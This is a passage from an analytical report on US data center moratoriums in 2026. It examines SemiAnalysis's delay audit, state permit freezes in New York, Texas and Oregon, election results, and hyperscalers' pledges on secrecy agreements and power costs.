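Iceotope argues in a post that investment turned away by one community "relocates" to another, but the post doesn't name any project that moved. Its evidence is a forecast from the credit rating agency Moody's that the six biggest US spenders on data centers will invest $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027. Spending on that scale shows that demand is still strong, but these companies would be building in new places whether or not a particular county had refused them. Much of the money also goes to chips and other equipment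 rather than to land and buildings.

None of the three trackers reports how many of its listed projects reappeared at another site, or how long that took. Caledonia is the closest to a documented move, because Microsoft said publicly that it would look for another site nearby. But Microsoft was already building a far larger campus in Mount Pleasant, in the same county. If it adds buildings there, outsiders won't be able to tell whether they replace the ones planned for Caledonia or would have been built anyway.

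Other moves would be even harder to trace. Developers often apply through shell companies, so the same project can return in another county under a new name. A developer may also be pursuing several sites for one data center, and if it loses one, it builds on another. And a hyperscaler that planned to lease a blocked building can lease from a different firm in a different state, so the computing capacity moves even though the original project is cancelled.

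It is also too early to expect much evidence that projects stopped since June have moved elsewhere. On Maryland's timetable, a developer that lost its site in July and immediately started again somewhere else would need 12 to 24 months for the new rezoning alone. Replacement applications for projects cancelled in 2025 have had time to appear, so it would be best for a tracker to start with those projects.

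Construction is also shifting between regions, but the bans are probably not the reason. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Georgia had almost 40 local moratoriums by the summer, so developers were unlikely to be going there to escape them. Buildings under construction in early 2026 also got their approvals before most of those moratoriums existed.

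Only 1.4% of the data center space in the largest markets was vacant, according to CBRE. A company that loses a planned building therefore can't easily rent an existing one and has to wait for another to be built.

Some local officials expect projects to move to neighboring towns. Superior acted because of Google's plan in Hermantown. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on 3 August after data center developers had approached neighboring communities, although nobody had proposed a project in Harpersville. A developer that has arranged power in one town would naturally look first at the towns around it, so votes like these could push it farther away, into a county that has not yet considered data centers or one that wants them.

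The trackers also report no US project that moved abroad after a local refusal. Opposition is growing in other countries too. In 2026, Data Center Watch extended its reporting to Europe, Australia and South Africa, where campaigners raise many of the same objections about power, water and how governments approve projects.

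## Why do most local moratoriums miss projects already planned?

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis compared local restrictions with the projects in its database to estimate how much computing capacity the moratoriums would delay. About 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with restrictions, but the firm expected only 1.5 GW of it to be delayed. By mid-October, these figures had risen to about 21 GW and 2.3 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that the 2.3 GW came from just three projects.

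This is consistent with the dozens of cancellations in 2026, because most of the cancelled projects had got no further than land deals and zoning hearings, while SemiAnalysis counts capacity that it expects developers to finish. The projects it counts are usually further along, and a moratorium tends to block steps that they completed long ago or won't reach for another year or two.

### How the audit worked

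SemiAnalysis tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images and reviews each site dozens of times a year, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). For the audit, its analyst Maya Barkin estimated which projects in moratorium areas the moratoriums would delay. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, most would escape because the restrictions miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 1 November 2026) similarly explains that most of the capacity already had some protection or wouldn't need the blocked approval until the pause was over.

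The database leaves out projects that the firm considers unlikely and dates many early-stage ones to 2028 or later, so the 20 GW is less than the total developers have announced in restricted areas. A developer that has announced a project but has no customer or grid agreement could lose its site to a moratorium without changing either of the audit's totals.

Between September and October, the share of capacity facing delay rose from 7.5% to 11%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the three delayed projects average about 770 MW, and one more project of that size would account for nearly the whole increase. The October figures also exclude Texas's freeze on state environmental permits, which can delay a project regardless of what its county has decided.

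SemiAnalysis's X post announcing the October figures doesn't name the three projects, and the firm sells its site-by-site data to subscribers. The published totals also give only the amount of capacity that would be late, so a campus delayed by three months would look the same as one delayed by two years.

### The site, the permit and the timeline

Many moratoriums cover land where nobody has a serious plan to build. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers in four Indiana counties with moratoriums (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White), and their firm's database listed no projects there beyond the early stages. Even the statewide moratorium that Maine's governor vetoed in April would have affected less than 5 MW of planned capacity.

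Places like these help explain how a country can have 500 restrictions and so little delay. But the 20 GW lies inside restricted areas, where restrictions can miss a site for narrower reasons, and they miss most of that capacity. An ordinance may exempt a project by name or by stage, as Lima, Ohio, did for Google. It may apply only to projects above a certain size, or only to part of a city. For example, AI Now Institute lists an Atlanta ban that covers only the Beltline Overlay District, a zone with extra rules along the city's loop of trails. A county's moratorium also usually stops at the limits of any city that does its own zoning.

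A pause on rezonings doesn't affect a developer whose land the county has already rezoned, as is normally the case for large campuses due to open soon. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and construction of a large AI site takes about two of those. Construction of a campus due at the end of 2027 would typically have started around the end of 2025, before nearly all of the restrictions existed. Broader moratoriums that also stop building permits can affect projects at later stages, but developers have the strongest legal protection at those stages.

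A developer may not need the blocked approval during the year or so that a moratorium lasts, because it may still be waiting for the utility to finish a grid study or for a manufacturer to deliver turbines. Meanwhile, it can keep working on power and air permits, then apply to the county once the pause ends.

### Why approved projects can continue

Vested rights are the main legal reason a moratorium doesn't stop a project the local government has already approved. Many ordinances, including Charlotte's, exempt existing projects, so their developers don't need to rely on vested rights.

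The threshold for protection differs by state, so a developer that filed a complete application the week before a moratorium is safe in some states and has to wait in others. It may also have to prove in court that it has the right to proceed, as ECO TIP West is trying to do in North Carolina, and the lawsuit can delay even a protected project by months.

Developers build large campuses in phases, and a permit for the first two buildings may not protect the next six. An audit that treats a whole campus as safe because construction has begun could therefore underestimate the risk to its later buildings. SemiAnalysis hasn't published how it handles phased campuses.

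### A hypothetical county

In a hypothetical example, a county stops accepting and deciding data center rezoning applications from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027, but its staff continue to process site plans and building permits. Three projects in the county have a combined capacity of 1,200 MW.

| Project | Size | Stage when the pause begins | Next rezoning step | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
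| A | 400 MW | Under construction on rezoned land | None | No delay |
| B | 500 MW | Waiting for the utility's grid study | Apply on 1 September 2027 | No delay |
| C | 300 MW | Rezoning under review | Board votes on 1 October 2026 | Vote moves to 1 October 2027 |

Project A doesn't need any of the approvals the county has paused. If the county had also paused building permits, A would have had to rely on a vested right to build. It would have a strong claim in any state because it already has its permits and has laid foundations. Project B wasn't planning to apply until two months after the pause ends, so it loses no time.

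The pause delays Project C by a year. The project had three months of review left when the pause began. The review resumes on 1 July 2027, and the board votes on 1 October 2027.

The pause delays campus C's opening by less than it delays construction. Suppose the developer needs nine months after the vote for plans and permits, then two years for construction. Without the pause, the building would have been ready in July 2029, but the utility couldn't have connected it until January 2030. With the pause, the building is ready in July 2030, a year later, but the campus opens only six months late because it would have had to wait for power until January 2030 anyway.

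An audit like SemiAnalysis's would record 1,200 MW in a restricted area and 300 MW delayed. If the county extended the pause by six months, to the end of 2027, B couldn't apply until January 2028, four months later than planned, and C would open a year late. The capacity affected would rise from 300 MW to 800 MW without any new projects. If the board voted against C when the pause ended, that denial would eliminate the 300 MW.

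### Can the audit be trusted?

SemiAnalysis sells the database behind the audit to technology companies, energy firms and large investors, and repeatedly urges readers of its articles to subscribe. Many of those customers have a financial stake in the building boom. But they would lose money by relying on an overly optimistic forecast, and the firm also advertises the delays it has caught, including at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas.

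After the audit, on 13 November, SemiAnalysis also cut its forecasts for spending on AI chips. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) lists the midterm election results among the reasons, because they had delayed 5.8 GW of US capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same delay, along with regulatory setbacks that further reduce the capacity expected in 2028. None of this overturns the finding about local moratoriums, since the new delay follows from the elections. But the new delay is more than twice the 2.3 GW in the October audit and was reported within a month of it, so the audit's low figure for local delay was not a forecast of political delays in general.

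Nobody without the firm's project list can confirm that the other 18.7 GW is safe, which is a bigger weakness than the firm's commercial interest. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that over six months their forecast of hyperscalers' self-built North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their forecast of leased capacity by less than 5%. The forecasts were stable, but they could still be wrong.

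The firm's best public evidence is a set of images showing 40 campuses in advanced construction, many with cooling and electrical equipment already installed. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) presents them in response to the investor Brad Gerstner, who called the firm's forecast for 2027 too aggressive. A moratorium on rezonings hasn't stopped those campuses. The images are much less useful for judging projects that still need a vote, which are the ones a moratorium is most likely to affect.

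Some trackers expected moratoriums to have a larger effect. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate had found more than ten new moratorium proposals in US states within a month. Sightline thought the trend would "meaningfully increase the risk of projects being delayed, withdrawn, and ultimately canceled," though it knew of only nine cancellations at the time. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline seems to follow mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Cancellations later rose sharply, but most of those in the third quarter came from denials and withdrawals.

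Some moratoriums do cover places where developers plan to build. Perkins Coie (2026) describes clusters of moratoriums in Michigan and Kansas, including Sedgwick and Marion counties in Kansas, as reactions to particular proposals. A moratorium passed for that reason would normally delay the project that prompted it. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's result if residents tend to learn of a project early, when the developer first asks for a rezoning. Such a project might not open until 2029 or 2030, so a one-year delay would not affect what opens in 2027. The emergency moratorium in McDonald, Ohio, follows this pattern.

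### Projects that developers never propose

The audit, like the cancellation trackers, can't include projects that developers dropped before proposing them. A company choosing between two counties may skip one because it has a moratorium, or because its neighbors have just passed several moratoriums, without filing anything there.

There is little evidence on whether moratoriums change where companies propose data centers. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* claims in its title that they do. It reports, for example, that opponents delayed or blocked at least 36 projects between May 2024 and June 2025. That figure includes only proposed projects, so it can't show how many others were never proposed. Better evidence would compare new applications in counties just outside a restricted area with those in similar counties farther away, before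 and after the restriction.

SemiAnalysis argues that the country already has far too many early-stage projects. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large power users have asked US utilities for more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of connections, about 25 times the data center capacity that JLL counted in operation across North America in 2025. SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative. If developers hold options on many more sites than they will ever use, losing some of them to moratoriums doesn't necessarily reduce how much they build.

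This is a good answer on the total number of sites but a weaker one on their quality. A site close to a high-voltage line, a gas pipeline and a water supply is worth more than a field with none of these, and a surplus of fields won't replace it. SemiAnalysis itself rates the queue poorly, which weakens the argument here, because a speculative project with no land rights or financing is a poor substitute for one that a moratorium has blocked.

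The effect would also take years to appear. If a project takes about four years from land purchase to delivery, one that a developer abandoned in July 2026 would have opened around 2030. Forecasts for 2027 would therefore be the same however many good projects the moratoriums had deterred.

### Delays without a moratorium

The audit also leaves out denials, which stopped more projects than bans did in the third quarter. The 2.3 GW figure therefore does not measure the full effect of local opposition.

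Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition often stops a proposed rezoning before work begins but rarely slows a well-funded project that is underway. They mention the developer Compass's withdrawal from a site in Prince William County, Virginia, and local governments' rejection of rezonings in Georgia. In nearly all such cases, they write, the project had no equipment on order, no grid agreement and no delivery planned for 2026.

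That argument is persuasive for 2026, the year it covers, but not for later years. A campus that opens in 2029 or 2030 has to start with a rezoning application, and a denial in 2026 removes that later capacity unless the developer finds another site in time.

Permit problems can seriously delay a project even without a moratorium. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that would generate its own power from gas. The state environment department received about 7,155 comments on the air permits, ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July. Oracle then withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells, but the pipeline that would supply their gas also had permit problems. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

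One Oracle campus was delayed by about two years, partly because the original plan kept its emissions just below a legal threshold and the state doubted that it could enforce the limit. But Knuhtsen and colleagues say organized opposition slowed every step. The delay was longer than a 12-month moratorium would normally cause, yet someone auditing local moratoriums would have no reason to include it.

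### What happens when a moratorium expires

When a moratorium nears its end, the local government may let it lapse and reopen applications under the old rules, extend it, adopt new rules that a developer can meet, or prohibit data centers outright. A project waiting out the pause can keep its plans unchanged only in the first case.

Most governments say they want time to write new rules, so a return to the old ones should be unusual. PulseAugur's *US sees over 50 temporary data center moratoriums amid regulatory shift*, an automated summary of a SemiAnalysis post, says local governments often lack the authority to make a moratorium permanent but can use the pause to enact more durable policies. A town that can't legally extend its moratorium for a second year can usually still rewrite its zoning code during the first.

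Groton and Monterey Park followed their moratoriums with bans, and North Tonawanda extended its moratorium. Three cases are too few to show what usually happens after a moratorium, and these are probably unrepresentative, because a moratorium that quietly lapses doesn't make the news the way a ban does.

Bommarito's survey is broader but can't answer the question either, because its total of 50 inactive moratoriums combines those that expired, were rescinded or were replaced, which have very different consequences for a developer.

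In the firm's review of candidates for governor, Barkin and colleagues worry much less about stricter conditions on building than about pauses, and their reasoning applies to counties as well. A developer facing conditions can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling design or negotiate an agreement with the community, and then build. This takes time and money, but during a pause the developer can only wait.

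Whether that holds depends on the condition. A hyperscaler could probably meet North Little Rock's rules on power and water, but no payment or redesign would get an AI campus under the size limit in Groton's ban. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* likewise stresses that moratoriums have different goals, and suggests that more openness, consultation and conservation could resolve some of the complaints before a government resorts to a moratorium.

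The audit is weakest on projects that escape a moratorium only because it is due to end before they need to apply. These projects are safe only if the moratorium does end, and on terms the developer can accept. Projects that are outside the moratorium's area or already have their permits will probably still be unaffected in a year. SemiAnalysis hasn't published how much of the 20 GW depends on moratoriums ending in time. Many of the moratoriums from June and July 2026 run for a year, so developers who planned to wait them out will start to learn the new terms in the summer of 2027.

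## What have states added to the local restrictions?

Between July and October 2026, the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon ordered state agencies to stop approving data centers. These orders can stop a project that no local moratorium affects, because even a site that has its rezoning and building permits usually needs state approval.

### Why a state pause covers more projects

A county's moratorium usually blocks zoning decisions, and only within that county. When a state stops issuing air, water and stormwater permits, the pause applies to every site in the state, whatever the local council has decided, so a developer can't avoid it by moving to the next county.

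State restrictions can also affect projects at a different stage. Most of the capacity that SemiAnalysis found inside local restrictions was safe because it had already passed the blocked step or wouldn't reach it until the pause was over. Those projects may still need an air permit or a grid connection. In the earlier hypothetical county, Project B lost no time to the county's pause because it was waiting for the utility's grid study anyway, but a state order that halted grid studies would delay it immediately.

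State orders also fill gaps in local authority. Texas counties generally cannot zone, so outside city limits the state is often the only government that can delay a project.

But a freeze on new permits doesn't cancel old ones, so a campus that already has all the permits it needs can keep building. All three governors also acted by instructing agencies they oversee, without a new law, so a governor can end a pause as quickly as it began, as happened in Texas in November.

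| State | Start (2026) | What the state stopped | Which data centers | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 14 July | Environmental permits, unless the application was already complete | 50 MW or more | When a statewide review is finished; the governor said within a year |
| Texas | 3 August | New connections to the main grid | All in the interconnection queue | After an audit, with a report due on 10 December |
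| Oregon | 8 September | Leases, sales and other uses of state property | Those on state land | 1 July 2027 |
| Texas | 21 September | Environmental permits | All | Lifted by 16 November |
| Oregon | 9 October | Air and water pollution permits | New or expanding | 1 July 2027 |

### New York

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centers. It requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to put permit applications on hold for facilities that can draw 50 MW or more. The affected permits can include those for wetlands, air, water and stormwater, according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWT. The order exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

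An application can proceed if the department had declared it complete by 14 July. Otherwise it is on hold, even if the developer has started construction. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) contrasts this with a bill that the state legislature passed on 4 June. The bill would exempt any project already under construction, but it would cover much smaller facilities, since it defines a data center as anything with a peak demand of 1 MW or more. Hochul had not signed the bill when she issued her order.

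The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs only zoning and building approval could go ahead. Few sites of 50 MW or more are likely to need only local approval, because their backup generators alone can require a state air permit. Massena's town board rejected a moratorium, but the 400 MW project there still has to wait if the developer still needed state permits and hadn't completed its applications by mid-July.

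Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but under the order it ends when the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The order sets no deadline for that study. On the separate question of grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish a proposal by 12 February 2027.

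DWT also lists several legal questions that a developer could take to court. One is whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive order. Another is whether a developer that already has some approvals, or has spent heavily, holds a vested right under New York law.

New York has a small data center market but many proposed projects. According to the order, the state's interconnection queue held nearly 12 GW of data center requests in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived during 2025. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* reports applications for 39 hyperscale data centers in a state that has four. But the New York–New Jersey market had only 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, against 11,275 MW in Virginia, and many of the data centers in the queue would probably never have been built. The order's direct effect on the national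 supply of computing is therefore modest, and several people quoted in the article were more interested in whether other states would copy it.

### Texas

Texas acted less than three weeks later. Its action matters far more to the hyperscalers because a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in the state, according to a CNN estimate cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

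In June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need, and told a campaign audience that he wanted to keep AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods. He was running for re-election while rural voters fought data centers across the state. Abbott had long courted the industry. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" as Google announced a $40 billion investment.

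On 3 August, Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the requests before ERCOT at more than 474 GW, over five times the highest demand the grid has ever recorded. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Each project had to report:

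- its tax breaks and other public money
- its expected power use, and any on-site power it planned to build
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and distance from neighbors
- who owns and controls it

No project could move forward until the audit was complete, and regulators were to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. The listed requirements are all disclosures and don't limit how much power or water a data center may use, so a serious developer mainly faced a delay.

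The audit covered small facilities and cryptocurrency mines as well as AI campuses, according to Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT also suspended "Batch Zero", the first round of a new process for studying large requests in groups instead of one at a time. Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) also reports this delay. Batch Zero was meant to speed up the queue, so suspending it also delayed the projects that had been closest to an answer.

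The August order had a gap, because a developer that builds its own gas plant may not need ERCOT's approval, and ERCOT's grid doesn't cover the whole state. On 21 September, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits for data center projects until the projects had completed the audits by ERCOT and the state's water planning agency. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to deal with on-site power. Gas turbines anywhere in Texas need an air permit from the TCEQ, which also handles stormwater permits for construction sites. The freeze could therefore stop a project that had its own power supply and the full support of its town.

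The water audit was also missing data, because as few as 28% of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey of their water use. A week before the freeze, Abbott had told the water agency to penalize those that didn't reply, but the freeze gave developers a much stronger reason to answer than a fine would.

Enforcement of the freeze was patchy for about the first month. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some construction permits had gone through the TCEQ's automated filing system without anyone stopping them. The agency then suspended 17 construction approvals, shut down the electronic system and required paper applications.

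### Oregon

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, also started with a narrow measure and widened it. On 8 September, she told state agencies to stop granting data centers any use of state property, including leases, easements, land-use permits and sales. Porter (2026), in *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*, gives the end date as 1 July 2027. This first order seems to have stopped no projects at first, since Kotek's office later said no state agency was considering a data center on state property.

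The second order was much broader. In a letter dated 9 October, Kotek instructed the Department of Environmental Quality to issue no air or water pollution permits for new or expanded data centers until July. According to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), most hyperscale data centers could not be built on public or private land without these permits. Kotek also told the department to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits to make room for data centers. Otherwise, a data center might have avoided needing its own discharge permit by connecting to a city's sewers.

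Kotek had repeatedly said that a governor couldn't impose a statewide moratorium without the legislature. The permit freeze came close to a moratorium without a vote. Kotek did not publicly announce the freeze before a debate with her Republican opponent, and the letter became widely known through Oregon Rural Action, a group that wants a three-year moratorium.

The group thinks the freeze could delay a hyperscale facility that Amazon plans in Boardman, where the company's air permit was still under review. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports that 700 people had signed a petition for a hearing on that permit. Few of the summer's local moratoriums obstructed a project publicly tied to a hyperscaler, so Boardman illustrates how a state can affect projects that local restrictions mostly did not. Amazon protested that the pause would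 eliminate thousands of construction jobs and halt billions of dollars in investment, but it did not say in its statement how much of that would be lost permanently and how much would be delayed by nine months.

Kotek wants to use the time to consider an advisory committee's recommendations and support new laws in the 2027 session, which begins in January. The committee was asked for a cost-benefit analysis, but in September, after nine months, it produced 20 pages of preliminary findings and questions. If the legislature leaves the main decisions until late in its session, the July date could be delayed.

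### Bills and guidance in other states

In early September, at least fifteen states were considering moratorium bills, but Heatmap News expected few if any to become law soon. Maine had come closest in April, when its legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

New Hampshire may be next. Governor Kelly Ayotte said she would put a moratorium proposal in her 2027 budget, after residents of Bow objected to a possible hyperscale project at a closed coal plant. The state has almost no data centers, so a pause there would barely affect the companies' plans. A pause in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, would affect them more. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* appeared in October alongside the news that a Virginia state senator had proposed a three-year moratorium,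 but that proposal is far from becoming law.

Pennsylvania has issued guidance, including a planning toolkit for data centers that contains a set of "GRID Standards". Jackson and Bernard list the toolkit among the resources local officials can use when they write their own rules.

### The elections of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on 3 November. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026, in the elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review for certain developments, including data centers.

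Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. Five were full bans (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida), and 12 were partial bans (eight in Ohio, three in Kansas and one in Maine). Opponents also won 13 other votes, presumably by defeating measures that would have helped a project.

The five full bans are a notable change from August, when the National League of Cities knew of only three permanent bans in the country.

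Forty out of 41 is still a poor guide to how the average town would vote, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, residents gathered signatures to force two referendums, scheduled for 1 December, on up to $55 billion in bonds for data center projects. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that these votes concern the financing and don't directly decide whether the data center gets built. Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a moratorium on 8 December.

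The governors' races could affect more capacity than all of these measures together. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues reviewed the 20 major-party nominees in ten states with large planned capacity additions. None wanted to simply keep the existing rules. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions, and each group was split about evenly by party.

In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passed new protections. Abbott had already frozen permits, but Hinojosa called his pause a "scam" and predicted he would lift it right after the election.

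In Georgia, Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms won after campaigning for a statewide pause (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). A state pause could stop projects even in the Georgia counties that still welcome them. Bottoms might need the legislature's approval for a full moratorium. The obvious alternative would be to freeze state permits, as Oregon did, if Georgia law gives the governor enough control over the agency that issues them.

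In Ohio and Oregon, both nominees for governor supported a pause, so a developer hoping for a quick return to normal permitting had little to gain whichever candidate won.

It is hard to tell how much data centers influenced these races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure includes people who support data centers, and the question didn't cover votes for governor. Still, the result suggests that few politicians will see data centers as a purely local issue in 2027.

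### Where Texas stands in early December

Hinojosa's prediction was off by nine days. On 13 November, Abbott's office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect nearby communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The freeze lasted about eight weeks, a delay that a project with some slack in its schedule could absorb.

The audit was not finished. Foxhall (2026) notes in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that community impact was only one of several subjects Abbott had asked officials to examine. ERCOT had received answers from 433 of 465 projects but hadn't published them. Abbott's September letter had also made permits depend on the water agency's audit, and neither Foxhall nor Mesa reports that the agency had finished it. Public Citizen called on the TCEQ's commissioners to resign for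 restarting permits without showing how they would use the findings.

One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley, where SpaceX plans a $24 billion data center. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 MW. The September order had extended the pause to this kind of project.

News reports from November describe only the end of the environmental freeze, not any change to grid connections, and Abbott's August order requires the full audit before any project moves forward. ERCOT plans to deliver its findings to the Public Utility Commission on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. ERCOT would still have to restart Batch Zero and complete its studies before connecting any projects.

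Abbott remains governor until 19 January 2027, so developers have about nine weeks from the restart to get environmental permits. They have good reason to hurry, because Hinojosa told a Texas television station that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", which suggests that permits issued before she takes office would stand. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect the rush to strengthen Democrats' demands for a firm stand and make an early deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely.

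From 19 January, Hinojosa can replace Abbott's instructions to the agencies and choose who chairs the utility commission and the TCEQ. To appoint new commissioners, she needs open seats and the state Senate's approval, so she may have to work with Abbott's appointees for a while.

Since winning, Hinojosa has sounded friendlier to the industry. She told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". The laws she wants would require licensed union labor, forbid secrecy agreements, end subsidies and give communities a say in where data centers go. Developers would also have to show that households won't pay more for power or water. A hyperscaler could accept most of these terms. If "a say" means a local veto, that would be the hardest part for developers, because it would give rural Texans a power over land use that their counties have never had.

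At least one of these demands has a good chance of passing. Twenty-three Texas state senators, including the Republican who chairs the Senate's finance committee, support a bill to repeal the data center sales tax exemption. Repeal would make building in Texas more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a project from getting permits.

The Texas legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May, and the bills it passes generally won't take effect until 1 September 2027. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that an unbroken freeze from September 2026 would last about eight months if it ended with the session, and close to a year if it continued until new laws took effect. Those estimates no longer apply because Abbott's restart interrupted the freeze. If Hinojosa imposes a new pause on her first day, it would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, or about seven and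 a half months if it continued to September. A project that lost the eight weeks in the fall and also misses the window before 19 January could lose six to nine months in total. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028.

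## What have developers changed to win approval?

When Texas elected Gina Hinojosa in November, the largest data center companies had already promised some of what she wants the law to require. By March 2026, Microsoft had offered to end secrecy agreements, forgo local property tax cuts and pay its full power costs. Seven companies signed a White House pledge on power costs that month, and Amazon and Google gave up secrecy agreements in October. A town can enforce such a promise only if it is written into a contract, a permit or a law.

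### Ending secret agreements

Local officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) promise not to reveal what a developer tells them. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that secrecy can get developers better deals on land and subsidies, or let them make locations compete against each other. The companies defend NDAs as a way to keep land prices from rising, according to Latitude Media. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed an NDA.

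Nondisclosure agreements can be strict. From March 2023, Pima County, Arizona, could not reveal even that it was discussing a project with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, unless the company agreed in writing or public-records law required disclosure. In Bessemer, Alabama, an agreement covering a 4.5-million-square-foot data center required city officials to destroy records, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*. The city released the agreement only after environmental groups threatened to sue.

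In March 2026, Microsoft became the first of the large companies to stop using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with government agencies. GeekWire reported that it called openness with communities "paramount". On 2 October, AWS chief executive Matt Garman announced that the company no longer used NDAs with government agencies on its projects. Google followed later that month. Cooter (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* that Meta, which had drawn criticism for its secrecy over a Louisiana data center called Hyperion, said only that it was reviewing its use of NDAs.

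Amazon's decision to stop using NDAs with government agencies came too late for Richmond County, North Carolina. County leaders told a Charlotte television station that they had signed NDAs before Amazon announced its $10 billion campus in June 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). The company has since held an information session for residents. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) notes that Amazon hasn't said whether it will release governments from agreements they have already signed. Details of older agreements can also remain hidden. A Google agreement with a water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, had page after page of redactions when an Atlanta station obtained it, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

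More importantly, these promises bind only the companies that made them, and even those companies could reverse them. Firms that build data centers to lease to hyperscalers can still ask for secrecy, so a hyperscaler could keep its own promise while leasing a building whose developer negotiated in secret. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes how local officials in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, negotiated under NDAs with one such developer, Applied Digital.

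Legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills to ban nondisclosure agreements for data centers. In August, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro barred the state agencies he oversees from using them.

### Paying for power

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The official text, Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), commits them to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need and to pay for all the power lines and other grid upgrades that serve their data centers. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.

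If a utility builds a substation for a campus that opens late or never opens, it still has to recover the cost. Without the promised minimum payment, households would carry that risk. The payment puts most of the cost on the company that asked for the substation.

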